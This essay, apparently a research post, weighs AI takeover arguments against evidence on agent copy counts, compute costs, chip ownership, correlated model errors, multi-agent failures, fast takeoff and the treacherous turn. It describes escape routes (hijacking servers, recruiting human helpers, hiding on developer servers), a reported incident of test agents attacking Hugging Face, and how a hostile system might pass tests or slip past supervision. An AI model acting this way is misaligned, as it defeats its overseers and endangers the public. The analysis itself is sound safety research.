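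The number of tokens in a person's working day is hard to define. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing OpenAI's daily token count by this gives the equivalent of 80 million workers. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 usually needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person one hour. By that measure, a working day corresponds to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get 7 million. A third approach, which divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, gives only about 100,000.

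"Thinking speed" can be a misleading measure because agents use many more words than people do on the same task. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second produces words about six times as fast as a person thinks them. By the same figures, it would still take between 33 minutes and five and a half hours on METR's one-hour tasks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that a leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. If those copies needed 30 times as many words as a person, most of the speed advantage would disappear. Speed also helps little while an agent is waiting for an experiment to finish or for somebody to answer an email.

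The October 2026 estimate starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, converted them into GB300-class chips, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33–171 million concurrent agents using leading models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so these would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

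With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a test in which one GB300 ran 57.5 agents with a model of this kind, while an older H200 ran 1.4. NVIDIA explains that the test replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many a system can serve at once without falling below set speeds. The results work out to about 16 watts per agent, a little less than a human brain uses, but NVIDIA was reporting on its own chips, and other operators may not match them.

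If Epoch AI assumed 57.5 agents per chip, its 1.9 billion agents imply about 33 million chips. With that many chips, the estimate for leading models works out to only one to five agents per chip. A takeover argument that combines the abilities of the best model with the number of copies possible with a model that needs less compute therefore mixes two populations whose sizes differ by a factor of 10 or more.

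Running all these agents at once would take every chip. AI companies also need chips to train models and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. To estimate how much money the agents might earn, Li and Bye assumed that a fifth of the computing power would serve paying customers. That share would run 7 to 34 million leading agents.

An hour count also doesn't measure the quality of the work. Epoch AI stressed that its 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, since the models could not do every task in those jobs. Whether millions of agents could work together effectively is a separate question.

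### Falling prices and rising bills

Copying counts as cheap if a copy costs little relative to the value of its work. This is already comfortably true for tasks that a model can do. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, while the engineer might be paid $50 to $100.

A given level of performance also gets cheaper quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% every quarter, or by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a difficult science exam with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well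 for 0.04 cents per question.

The fall in that example is faster than average, partly because prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a new level. At first the price falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls less than fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, so a fall in price does not mean an equal fall in the chips needed per copy. Chip performance per dollar improves by only 49% a year, and most of the remaining fall in price must come from smaller or better models, better software and thinner profit margins.

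Yet the bill for using the best models has not shrunk in the same way. Zhu (2026) analysed more than 21,000 posted prices for over 3,000 models in *The Price of Intelligence*. At constant quality, the price per token fell by about half each year in 2025 and 2026, although the rate changed a lot when Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. This is much slower than Roodman's 13-fold fall, probably because Roodman followed the cheapest way to reach a score while Zhu looked at prices across the market. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more tokens.

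These findings are compatible because they hold different things fixed. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a new model writes 12 times as many tokens on a hard problem, that problem costs 20% more. But the new model may solve problems that the old one could not solve at any price, and customers can use a much cheaper small model for the old problems. Spending therefore keeps rising for people who always want the best answer to the hardest question, while it falls sharply for those content with last year's performance.

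The cost of running copies therefore depends on what a takeover plan requires them to do. If routine programming or persuasive emails are enough, the cost of running many copies is falling fast. If every copy has to work at the limit of what AI can do, each one may need a large share of a chip and millions of tokens per task. An ability that is at first too expensive to run in more than a few copies may still become common within a year or two. At the early rate of decline, work that costs $1,000 an hour when a model first manages it would cost about $13 an hour a year later.

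### Who owns the chips

AI companies and cloud providers own most of the hardware that can run large models, and that hardware is concentrated in a few countries. About 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

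A company that wants millions of copies of its own model can run them on chips it already has, and the copies' work may pay for more chips. Cold Takes treats this as the default scenario, in which people create a huge population of AI systems because it is profitable, and the systems never have to secretly copy themselves to other computers. In that scenario, owning the chips is a safeguard only while the owners can tell that something is wrong and are willing to switch the chips off.

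Running copies is much harder for an AI that doesn't have permission. In controlled tests, some agents have copied themselves to another machine, but copying the file is easier than getting the chips to run it, which somebody has to pay for.

An agent could rent its copies. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, an instance that writes 50 tokens a second continuously costs $1.80 an hour, or about $16,000 a year. A thousand instances would cost about $16 million a year, and a million would cost about $16 billion. The agent might pay less if it rented chips directly, since this price includes the seller's profit, but it would also have to pay to process its input.

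Cold Takes describes how such an AI might grow from a small start. It breaks into a few servers, copies itself, and recruits people who rent more servers in their own names. The copies earn money, for example by trading on financial markets, and spend it on running more copies. The cloud provider would see what looks like an ordinary customer. The arithmetic could work, because a copy that does $50 of work and costs $10 to run leaves $40, enough to run four more.

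The copies can grow only as fast as they find paying work. They also need bank accounts and human helpers, and each of these could expose them. They would have to outbid other customers for computing power, too. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them was growing only 3.4-fold, and it expected access to the best models to become more expensive if this continued. A few thousand hidden instances seem plausible. One of the newest chips can run one to five leading agents, so a million agents would need at least 200,000 of these chips, and it is hard to see how anyone could rent that many without being questioned. A million agents using a model as cheap to run as DeepSeek V4 Pro might need only about 17,000 chips.

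An AI could also stay on its developer's servers. If it found security holes in them, it might appear to work normally while using part of the data centre for its own plans. This would avoid the rent, but the data centre's staff could still cut the power. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for such an AI, but expects a large population of AIs to find some way round it, for instance by getting human allies to buy property and servers. That argument assumes the population is already large. An AI with only a few copies would have to find a safe place to run before it had that many copies to help.

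Ownership of data centres limits smaller models much less. In 2025, the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Millions of people own such cards, and an agent could rent or hijack some of them for far less than a data centre costs. Each card would run only a few instances, with short contexts. Running a trillion-parameter model across many cards would be very slow, because the parts of the model have to exchange results for every token, and a home internet connection is thousands of times slower than the links inside a rack.

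## Whether many copies work better than one

A million copies add little to a takeover attempt if they repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Bostrom expected copies to avoid both problems. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. Such a clan would avoid the disagreements that make large human groups inefficient, and its members, perhaps a billion of them, would pool their memories every hour. Bostrom's definition of a clan includes the common goal, so it leaves open whether copies of a real model would form one.

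### Three ways to pool what copies learn

The simplest way for copies to work together is to write to each other. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) describes a team of agents that did this. Each agent added records to a shared log and could send files to the others, and every record named the earlier ones it built on. After a false start, the hardest theorem held the team up for another week. Then the agent that checked the proofs supplied two missing tools, and one agent finished the proof overnight, reusing much of an earlier attempt.

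Text also gets around the need for a standard format, which Bostrom gave as a limit on memory sharing. OpenAI agents wrote these proofs and an Anthropic agent checked them, yet they could all use the same notes.

Copies that communicate through text share only what they think to write down. A single agent can see its whole history, while a team has to compress that history into messages, which loses information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss a "coordination tax". Reading the messages also takes a lot of compute. If 1,000 copies each write a 1,000-token note and every copy reads all the notes, they read about a billion tokens, and doubling the number of copies quadruples the total.

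In a population of a billion copies, each copy could read only a tiny fraction of what the others wrote. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens an hour, so a million-token context window has room for the hourly output of five or six other copies. A billion copies would write 180 trillion tokens an hour, 12 times as much as the modern training set that Morris and colleagues describe. The copies could store all this in a searchable database, which is close to what Bostrom wrote about synchronizing databases. Any copy could then look up what another had learned, but only if it thought to search for it.

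A more ambitious way to combine what the copies learn is to fine-tune each one on its own experience and then merge the weights. The two-weight network that illustrated catastrophic forgetting shows why simple averaging can fail. One copy learns only that the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2, and ends with the weights 1 and 1. Another learns only that 1 and 0 should give 3, and ends with the weights 3 and 0. Averaging the weights gives 2 and 0.5, so the merged network outputs 2.5 instead of 2 on the first task and 2 instead of 3 on the second.

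The copies can avoid this by merging much more often. They start from the same weights, each works out a small adjustment from its own experience, and all of them apply the average before continuing. This amounts to training one network on everything, so in the example it leads to the weights 3 and −1, which solve both tasks. Genewein and colleagues list such sharing among identical instances as a possible digital advantage, but give no measurements. Each adjustment can be as large as the file of weights, which takes about 13 minutes to send for a trillion-parameter model. Copies in separate data centres could therefore exchange adjustments about four times an hour, whereas training normally takes many thousands of steps.

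The remaining way is to collect the copies' records, train one model on them, and replace every copy with the result. This can transfer skills that nobody managed to put into words, but it can also miss rare facts. Zweiger and colleagues' small model, for example, was trained on 200 passages and still got most questions about them wrong. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. Training on everything the copies write would therefore take more arithmetic than their work did, so a developer would have to choose which records to keep.

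Genewein and colleagues add that watching somebody else act can be a poor way to learn to act. Suppose an agent is told by phone which of two keys opens a cabinet, but the log records only that the agent took the red key and the cabinet opened. A model trained on many such logs may learn that whichever key it picks will fit. Without the phone call, the model would pick a key at random and be confident that it would work.

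Copies can already share what they learn through text within the hour, but this is more like sharing a library than sharing a memory. Only changing the weights could give them a shared memory, and that is slow, expensive and liable to erase other things they have learned.

### Copies make the same mistakes

Pooled knowledge helps less if every copy misreads it in the same way. Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger comparison of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, while random choice would give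 13%.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people presumably choose them too. It is more worrying that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. These models may therefore be worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

Copies of one model should resemble each other more closely than different models do, although the random choice of tokens introduces some variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, such as requests for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They measured similarity by using software to turn the answers into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity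 above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

These scores exaggerate the effect. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they answered the same question. They also point out that nobody gave the questions to people for comparison, and they got more varied answers by changing only the prompt. They still found some of the effect. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

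Shared errors make voting among copies much less useful. Suppose each copy is wrong on 10% of questions. In the middle column below, the copies' errors are independent. In the last column, every copy gives the same wrong answer to 8% of the questions, and the other errors are independent.

| Copies voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
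| 3 | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 8.0% |

With shared errors, a million copies would still be wrong 8% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that there is a general limit on voting. The share of questions a vote gets right can't exceed the share that at least one member of the group gets right. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models that Chen tested failed the same 5.2%, though that is only 17 problems. A calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted 2.3%, so pairwise comparisons can underestimate how often a large group fails together. Chen also found that a mixed group of models did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality, so copies of a single model are a poor choice for a voting group.

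Voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the benchmark's questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes passed over a correct answer. Many copies are therefore most useful where something other than agreement can identify the good answer, such as a program that checks proofs.

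### Teams that failed and teams that succeeded

Agents can also divide a job among themselves, which creates new problems. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work in seven software frameworks. They noted that teams often performed only slightly better than single agents on popular benchmarks, and they identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

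- System design: the set-up of the team is at fault, for example because the agents' roles are unclear.
- Misalignment between agents: the agents misunderstand each other, pursue conflicting objectives or fail to coordinate.
- Task verification: nobody checks the work properly, so one agent's mistake passes to the next.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures in teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one team, the agents criticized each other's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a minority view that was correct. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

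Teams of agents can also fail in ways specific to software. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a team in which one agent wrongly announced that it had solved a mathematical problem. Two of the three checkers found fault with the proof. The third never judged it because its connection failed, but the system recorded the failure as a rejection, so the stored result looked like a unanimous verdict.

Cemri and colleagues studied models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as arguing that better models would not be enough, because even an organization of capable individuals can fail if its structure is bad. That seems right, but better models can also help design better structures.

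How much a team helps depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, giving both the same tools and computing power. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's, on financial analysis that splits easily into parts, to 70% worse, on planning in which each step depends on the ones before. Adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Teams whose members worked separately multiplied errors 17.2-fold by the researchers' measure, and a central agent that checked the work reduced this to 4.4-fold.

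Because the budgets were equal, a team of ten had to share the computing power that a single agent had to itself. That is a fair test of efficiency but a somewhat harsh test of the copying premise. In the usual takeover argument, every new copy brings its own hardware, so a team can be wasteful and still achieve more than one agent.

The successes of 2026 were of this kind, including two described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026). In August, an Anthropic model working on the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved, generated more than 600 ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. It proved that more than 66% of certain zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, up from about 42%. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. They wrote about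 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each.

Google DeepMind's results in number theory came from Cogentic, a system that coordinates several agents. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the system proved one of the conjecture's predictions about the statistics of class groups. (A class group measures how far a number system departs from the rule that every number factors into primes in only one way.) It also proved that a fixed share of these number systems have class groups whose size is divisible by three. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work. Faisal's *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (2026) reports that people contributed only the initial prompt for six earlier Cogentic papers, including one on factoring whole numbers.

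Mathematics suits large teams of agents unusually well, because a proof checker can pick the one good proof out of thousands of attempts. Some teams also have agents assigned to disagree. In *Stellar Colosseum*, by Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), reviewers attack every candidate proof, and their objections stay attached to the proof as other agents combine the candidates. Lin and colleagues chose this over a vote because agreement can hide a shared error.

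None of the big results shows how well a single agent would have done with the same budget. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison, but on only three problems. On one of them, GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance when it worked alone, but succeeded without help when run in software that alternates between writing a proof and checking it. Organization apparently matters even when the copies all know the same things.

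Many copies work less well on tasks that have no automatic check. Gusev and Bernal Neira had swarms of agents work on optimization and physical science with no ideas from people. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that checking everything would take them months.

### Whether copies pursue the same goal

People gave all these teams their goals. For a copy clan to turn against its owners, most of its members would have to share a goal that nobody had assigned.

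Copies with identical weights can still work against each other, because what a model does depends on its context as well as its weights. If one instance represents the buyer of a house and another the seller, each tries to get a better price at the other's expense. Copies with the same goal can also conflict if the goal refers to the agent itself. For example, two instances that each try to keep themselves running will compete for the last free chip.

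There are still good reasons to expect copies to coordinate better than people. Copies share every tendency that training has built into their weights, whereas people differ in upbringing, interests and loyalties. Copies can also predict each other. Suppose two agents each gain 3 if both keep a secret and 1 if both betray it, while an agent that betrays alone gains 4 and leaves the other with nothing. If the agents are strangers, each gains more by betraying, whatever the other does. But two copies in the same situation will probably make the same choice, so the likely outcomes are 3 each or 1 each, and an agent that reasons this way keeps the secret.

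The strongest reason to expect many copies to work better than one is that an agent can copy its context along with its weights. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital replication includes this memory state. An agent that had settled on a plan could start a thousand instances that all began with that plan. They would diverge only as their experiences differed, and they could share information to limit the divergence.

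Copies that start out in different jobs would find it harder to co-operate. An instance that handles insurance claims would have to find others with the same intention and decide whether to trust them. A message that seems to come from another copy could come from an operator testing the instance's loyalty, and having the same weights as the other copies does not help it tell the difference. Cemri and colleagues' categories of failure also cover conflicting objectives in teams that were designed to co-operate.

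The best evidence that agents can coordinate without direction is a July 2026 incident, which Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize. Agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got onto the internet and turned an outside service into an unauthorized message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face without any human directing it.

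Hundreds of agents can work together for days without a human leader, but it is less clear that they did so because of a shared goal in their weights. They were all in cybersecurity tests, so their contexts were probably similar, and they could read each other's messages. Even in these conditions, about 500 agents on the board did not join the attack.

A takeover argument depends heavily on how the copies are created. If one agent with a plan makes them, Bostrom's claim about common goals is plausible. If a company starts millions of instances for millions of customers, the instances will share a goal of their own only if training has given the weights an aim strong enough to affect behavior in very different contexts. Nobody has shown that current models have such an aim, but it would be hard to rule out by testing a few contexts.

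### One flaw in every copy

Copies also share weaknesses. If a message makes one instance abandon its instructions, it will probably work on most of the others. A developer can use this against a hostile clan of copies. Because the developer has the weights, it can run a private copy, try thousands of ways to make that copy reveal a plan, and use the successful ones on the rest. Criminals who have the weights can search for weaknesses in the same way and then attack every user of the model at once.

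Shared flaws also reduce the protection people normally get from asking somebody else. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated companies that each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If 20 companies ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the 20th power). When each company picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% of applicants got no interview, because the models tended to reject the same people.

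The same problem affects companies that use AI to supervise AI. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model grade another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it would also have made. Models from the grader's own company often benefited most. A copy that checks another copy's code may therefore miss the same security hole, even if neither intends harm. Using a checker from a different company helps, but the best models from different companies also share many errors, so a human reviewer or an ordinary test program may catch errors that adding more models would not.

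## Takeover arguments that need a fast-improving, error-free machine

Two of the best-known takeover arguments rely on easy self-upgrading and exact computation, the premises that have held up worst so far. In the first, a single system improves itself so fast that nobody can stop it. In the second, a system hides its aims for years without a mistake that gives it away. Bostrom set out both in *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky has also defended the first.

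### How large a lead has to be

In both arguments the system ends up with a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead over everyone else, so no fixed level of ability guarantees it. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that would have let somebody dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter about such leads, one participant cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that the Spanish victories owed much to European diseases and that many local rebels had joined the invaders. A later commenter thought the rebels' role made the comparison better, because an AI could also win by backing one human faction against another.

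The other case was the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. One participant thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would probably not have crippled it. Even a very large lead in one technology may therefore not give a decisive advantage.

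### One system that improves itself within days

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs Bostrom's main argument as a list of premises. One central premise is that if superintelligence arrives, some superintelligent agent will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The fastest version of the argument needs several steps to establish this premise.

1. An AI system becomes about as good at AI research as the people who built it.
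2. It improves itself, each improvement helps with the next, and within days or weeks it is far more capable than all of humanity.
3. No other system is within days or weeks of catching up.
4. With this lead, it can get money, computers, weapons and human helpers faster than people can respond.
5. Its goals conflict with humanity's, so it takes lasting control.

The evidence weakens the second premise most. The first is not true of current agents, which do badly at open-ended research, but it could become true. The last is about goals, and evidence about memory or arithmetic has little bearing on it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the debate over what goals an advanced AI would have and consider it unsettled.

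In Bostrom's argument for fast improvement, a system's rate of improvement is the skilled effort that goes into improving it (optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). Bostrom expected the effort to rise sharply after the "crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself.

Bostrom's worked example is too slow for the argument. As Thorstad recounts it, the system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, so this one is only moderate. But most of the growth comes at the end. In the same equation, intelligence takes about a week to go from 100 to 1,000 times its starting level.

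That last week requires many rounds of improvement in a few days. In each round, an AI system improves itself or builds a successor, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time this takes the "generation time". A round may take months or years, and the essay proves that growth like that in Bostrom's example is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If a round takes three months, a takeoff within days would have to happen in a single jump from one model to the next.

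Some rounds of improvement are short, as when an agent rewrites its own software, but larger gains in the network itself have come from training runs that can take months.

A single huge jump is still conceivable. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss one in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their main example is the human brain, which has the same general layout as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. A gradual increase in size and quality was enough to produce a species that went to the moon. They also compare AI to nuclear fission, where a reaction that would die out runs away instead if the number of further neutrons each neutron leads to rises, on average, from slightly below one to slightly above it.

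The fission example shows that a smooth change can have an abrupt effect, but how abrupt depends on the generation time. At 1.01 new neutrons for each old one, the number of neutrons nearly triples in 100 generations, which pass in a tiny fraction of a second. At three months per generation, the same growth would take 25 years. AI systems may gain far more than 1% per generation, but the analogy can't be used to estimate how much.

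Others have doubted the speed for more general reasons. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that science and engineering projects take longer than hours or days, and finds it implausible that a single missing insight separates current AI from superhuman intelligence. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier session of the reading group, noted that a stock of cheap hardware or unread text can speed up a system only once, and thought both had probably run out. Language models have since trained on much of the web, which supports the point about text. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that AI could still plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks, but the takeover argument needs this speed to be likely, not just plausible.

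### If improvement takes months and rivals are close

If each round of improvement instead takes months, needs large data centres and happens at several companies at once, rivals a few months behind would still be competitive. These conditions describe AI development in 2026 fairly well.

A lead of a few months can be large if progress is fast enough. If ability doubles every d months, a company that is m months ahead has 2^(m/d) times the ability of its rival. A six-month lead therefore gives it twice the ability if ability doubles every six months, and 64 times the ability if it doubles every month. In Bostrom's example, the leader needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A rival six months behind would still be three months short of the crossover when the leader finished.

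A 64-fold gain in efficiency means that the same chips can run 64 times as many AI researchers, but "64 times the ability" is hard to interpret because intelligence has no agreed unit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear on the usual Elo rating scale but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Bales and colleagues add that if people can only rank levels of intelligence, calling one level a certain multiple of another makes no sense.

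Even a large lead in productivity might not be decisive. In Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered a project with a budget of $1 billion. If it became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce about $10 trillion worth of output, still only a modest fraction of the world's total. But leading AI companies now start with much larger budgets. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing power in late 2026, so a 250-fold gain would reach the same $10 trillion.

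Another participant objected that a project does not have to outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it seize theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

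The need for data centres makes it harder to improve an AI system unnoticed. In 2014 Bostrom thought AI research would be difficult to monitor because it required only a personal computer. The largest training runs now take place in a few huge buildings, and a government that wanted to stop one would know where to find it. This gives little protection if the government and the company both want the system to keep improving.

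Competition between AI companies has mixed effects on takeover risk. In six Cold War races for technologies such as the atomic bomb and the satellite, Bostrom found that the runner-up was between one month and five years behind. If AI companies are similarly close, people defending themselves against one system could get help from others almost as capable, though those systems may have the same flaws. But competition also gives companies a reason to spend less time on safety, as Bales and colleagues note.

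Yudkowsky and Soares do not think their argument depends on a fast-improving, error-free machine. They consider a very fast takeoff "decently likely", but say they need only the claim that AI systems will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Bales and colleagues similarly allow that an intelligence explosion could still happen if each gain took years of trial and error.

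They are right that a slow machine could end up as powerful as a fast one. But in the original argument, speed also explains why nobody intervenes. If the change takes a week, people have no time to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. If it takes three years, the argument needs an extra premise, that people will have the time and fail to use it. That may well be true, but it depends on governments and companies, and the speed of computers does not support it. A review on the legal and security site Lawfare similarly lists three questions that the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

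### One system that hides its aims

Bostrom named the other argument the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, tells it as a story. Some AI systems that drive trucks and fly military drones cause fatal accidents. Investigators blame errors of judgment, and engineers respond by making the systems smarter. Accidents become rarer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a closed environment, where it behaves perfectly, and they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning.

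The argument depends on what a good test result can prove. A friendly system passes the test because it is friendly. A hostile one passes because it has worked out that failing would get it retrained or shut down. The result is the same, so it does not tell the researchers which system they have. Spelled out, the argument has these premises:

1. The system has a lasting aim that its developers would reject.
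2. It understands that revealing the aim now would lead them to change it or shut it down, so it behaves as they want.
3. It keeps this up in every test and every job, with no slip that people notice and understand.
4. The aim survives until the system or a successor is strong enough to win.
5. The system recognizes that moment and takes control.

The evidence on errors weakens the third premise. If a hostile system sometimes makes mistakes, tests can provide evidence about whether a system is hostile. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a system is hostile, and they run 100 tests, each with a 1% chance of exposing a hostile system. A hostile system would pass all 100 about 37% of the time. If the system passes them all, the chance that it is hostile falls from 10% to about 4%, whereas it would stay at 10% if a hostile system never made mistakes.

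The fourth premise also has a problem, because agents keep so little of their experience. An agent loses a plan it forms in one session unless it writes the plan down, and people can read its notes. But a hidden aim can persist without memory if training has built it into the weights. The agent can then conclude in every new session that it is too early to act, without any record of earlier sessions. It is harder for the aim to survive the move to a new model, which developers may train on different data and whose aims may differ. Bostrom suggested that a system might not mind being replaced if it expected its successor to have a similar goal.

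### How many mistakes a secret plan can survive

A slip ends a takeover plan only if someone notices it, understands it and acts in time. Suppose the plan involves 10,000 actions in which a slip could expose it. To have an even chance of completing them all without exposure, the agent must keep the risk below about 0.007% per action. If people notice and understand only one slip in 100, the agent can slip in about 0.7% of its actions and still have that chance. An agent with a fairly ordinary error rate could therefore carry out such a plan under poor supervision, but not under good supervision.

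More copies make secrecy harder, which is a problem for takeover arguments that assume both a vast number of copies and perfect secrecy. If a million instances each perform 1,000 such actions, for a total of a billion, the tolerable slip rate falls to about one in 14 million. This assumes that slips are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the number of different slips may be much smaller, but developers who find one can then look for it in every copy.

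An agent that notices and repairs its errors could fix code it can test in private or a message it has not yet sent, but once a person has read an incriminating message, the agent can only try to explain it away.

A slip would be easy to explain as an ordinary error, because AI systems make strange mistakes every day. An engineer who sees an agent alter a log may assume it is another odd habit from training, and would usually be right. In Bostrom's story, too, people treat each accident as a technical fault that better engineering will fix. Unreliability therefore causes slips but also makes them look innocent. Bostrom even suggested that a system might malfunction deliberately, to persuade engineers that they had learned something useful and should trust the next system more.

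The plan also has to stay secret only until it succeeds. The OpenAI agents behind the unauthorized message board used it for six days, so people evidently do not always stop such activity within hours. A two-day plan would tolerate far more mistakes than a ten-year one.

Concealment is also harder for an agent that has to write out its reasoning to plan anything complicated, because its developers can read the plan. A commenter on *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 essay, argued that most stories about scheming AI would not apply to such an agent if it could not hide messages in its text. The commenter saw about a 15% chance that AI able to automate research would still be unable to plan without writing, and another commenter thought the chance was much higher. Models have since become much better at doing arithmetic without writing out the steps, so this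 protection seems to be getting weaker, although arithmetic is far simpler than plotting.

One version of the treacherous turn involves no early deception. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that a weak agent may co-operate because trade is its best option, and stop when it becomes able to take what it wants by force. Bostrom's example is a system with the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful. Later it finds that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. A test during the first period would find no secret plan and catch no slip, because the system has not yet thought of the electrodes. Evidence about error rates therefore does not weaken this version.

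### The objection from future machines

Nearly all the evidence against these arguments comes from current neural networks. The arguments are about machines that do not exist yet, so a critic can fairly ask why those machines should have the same limits.

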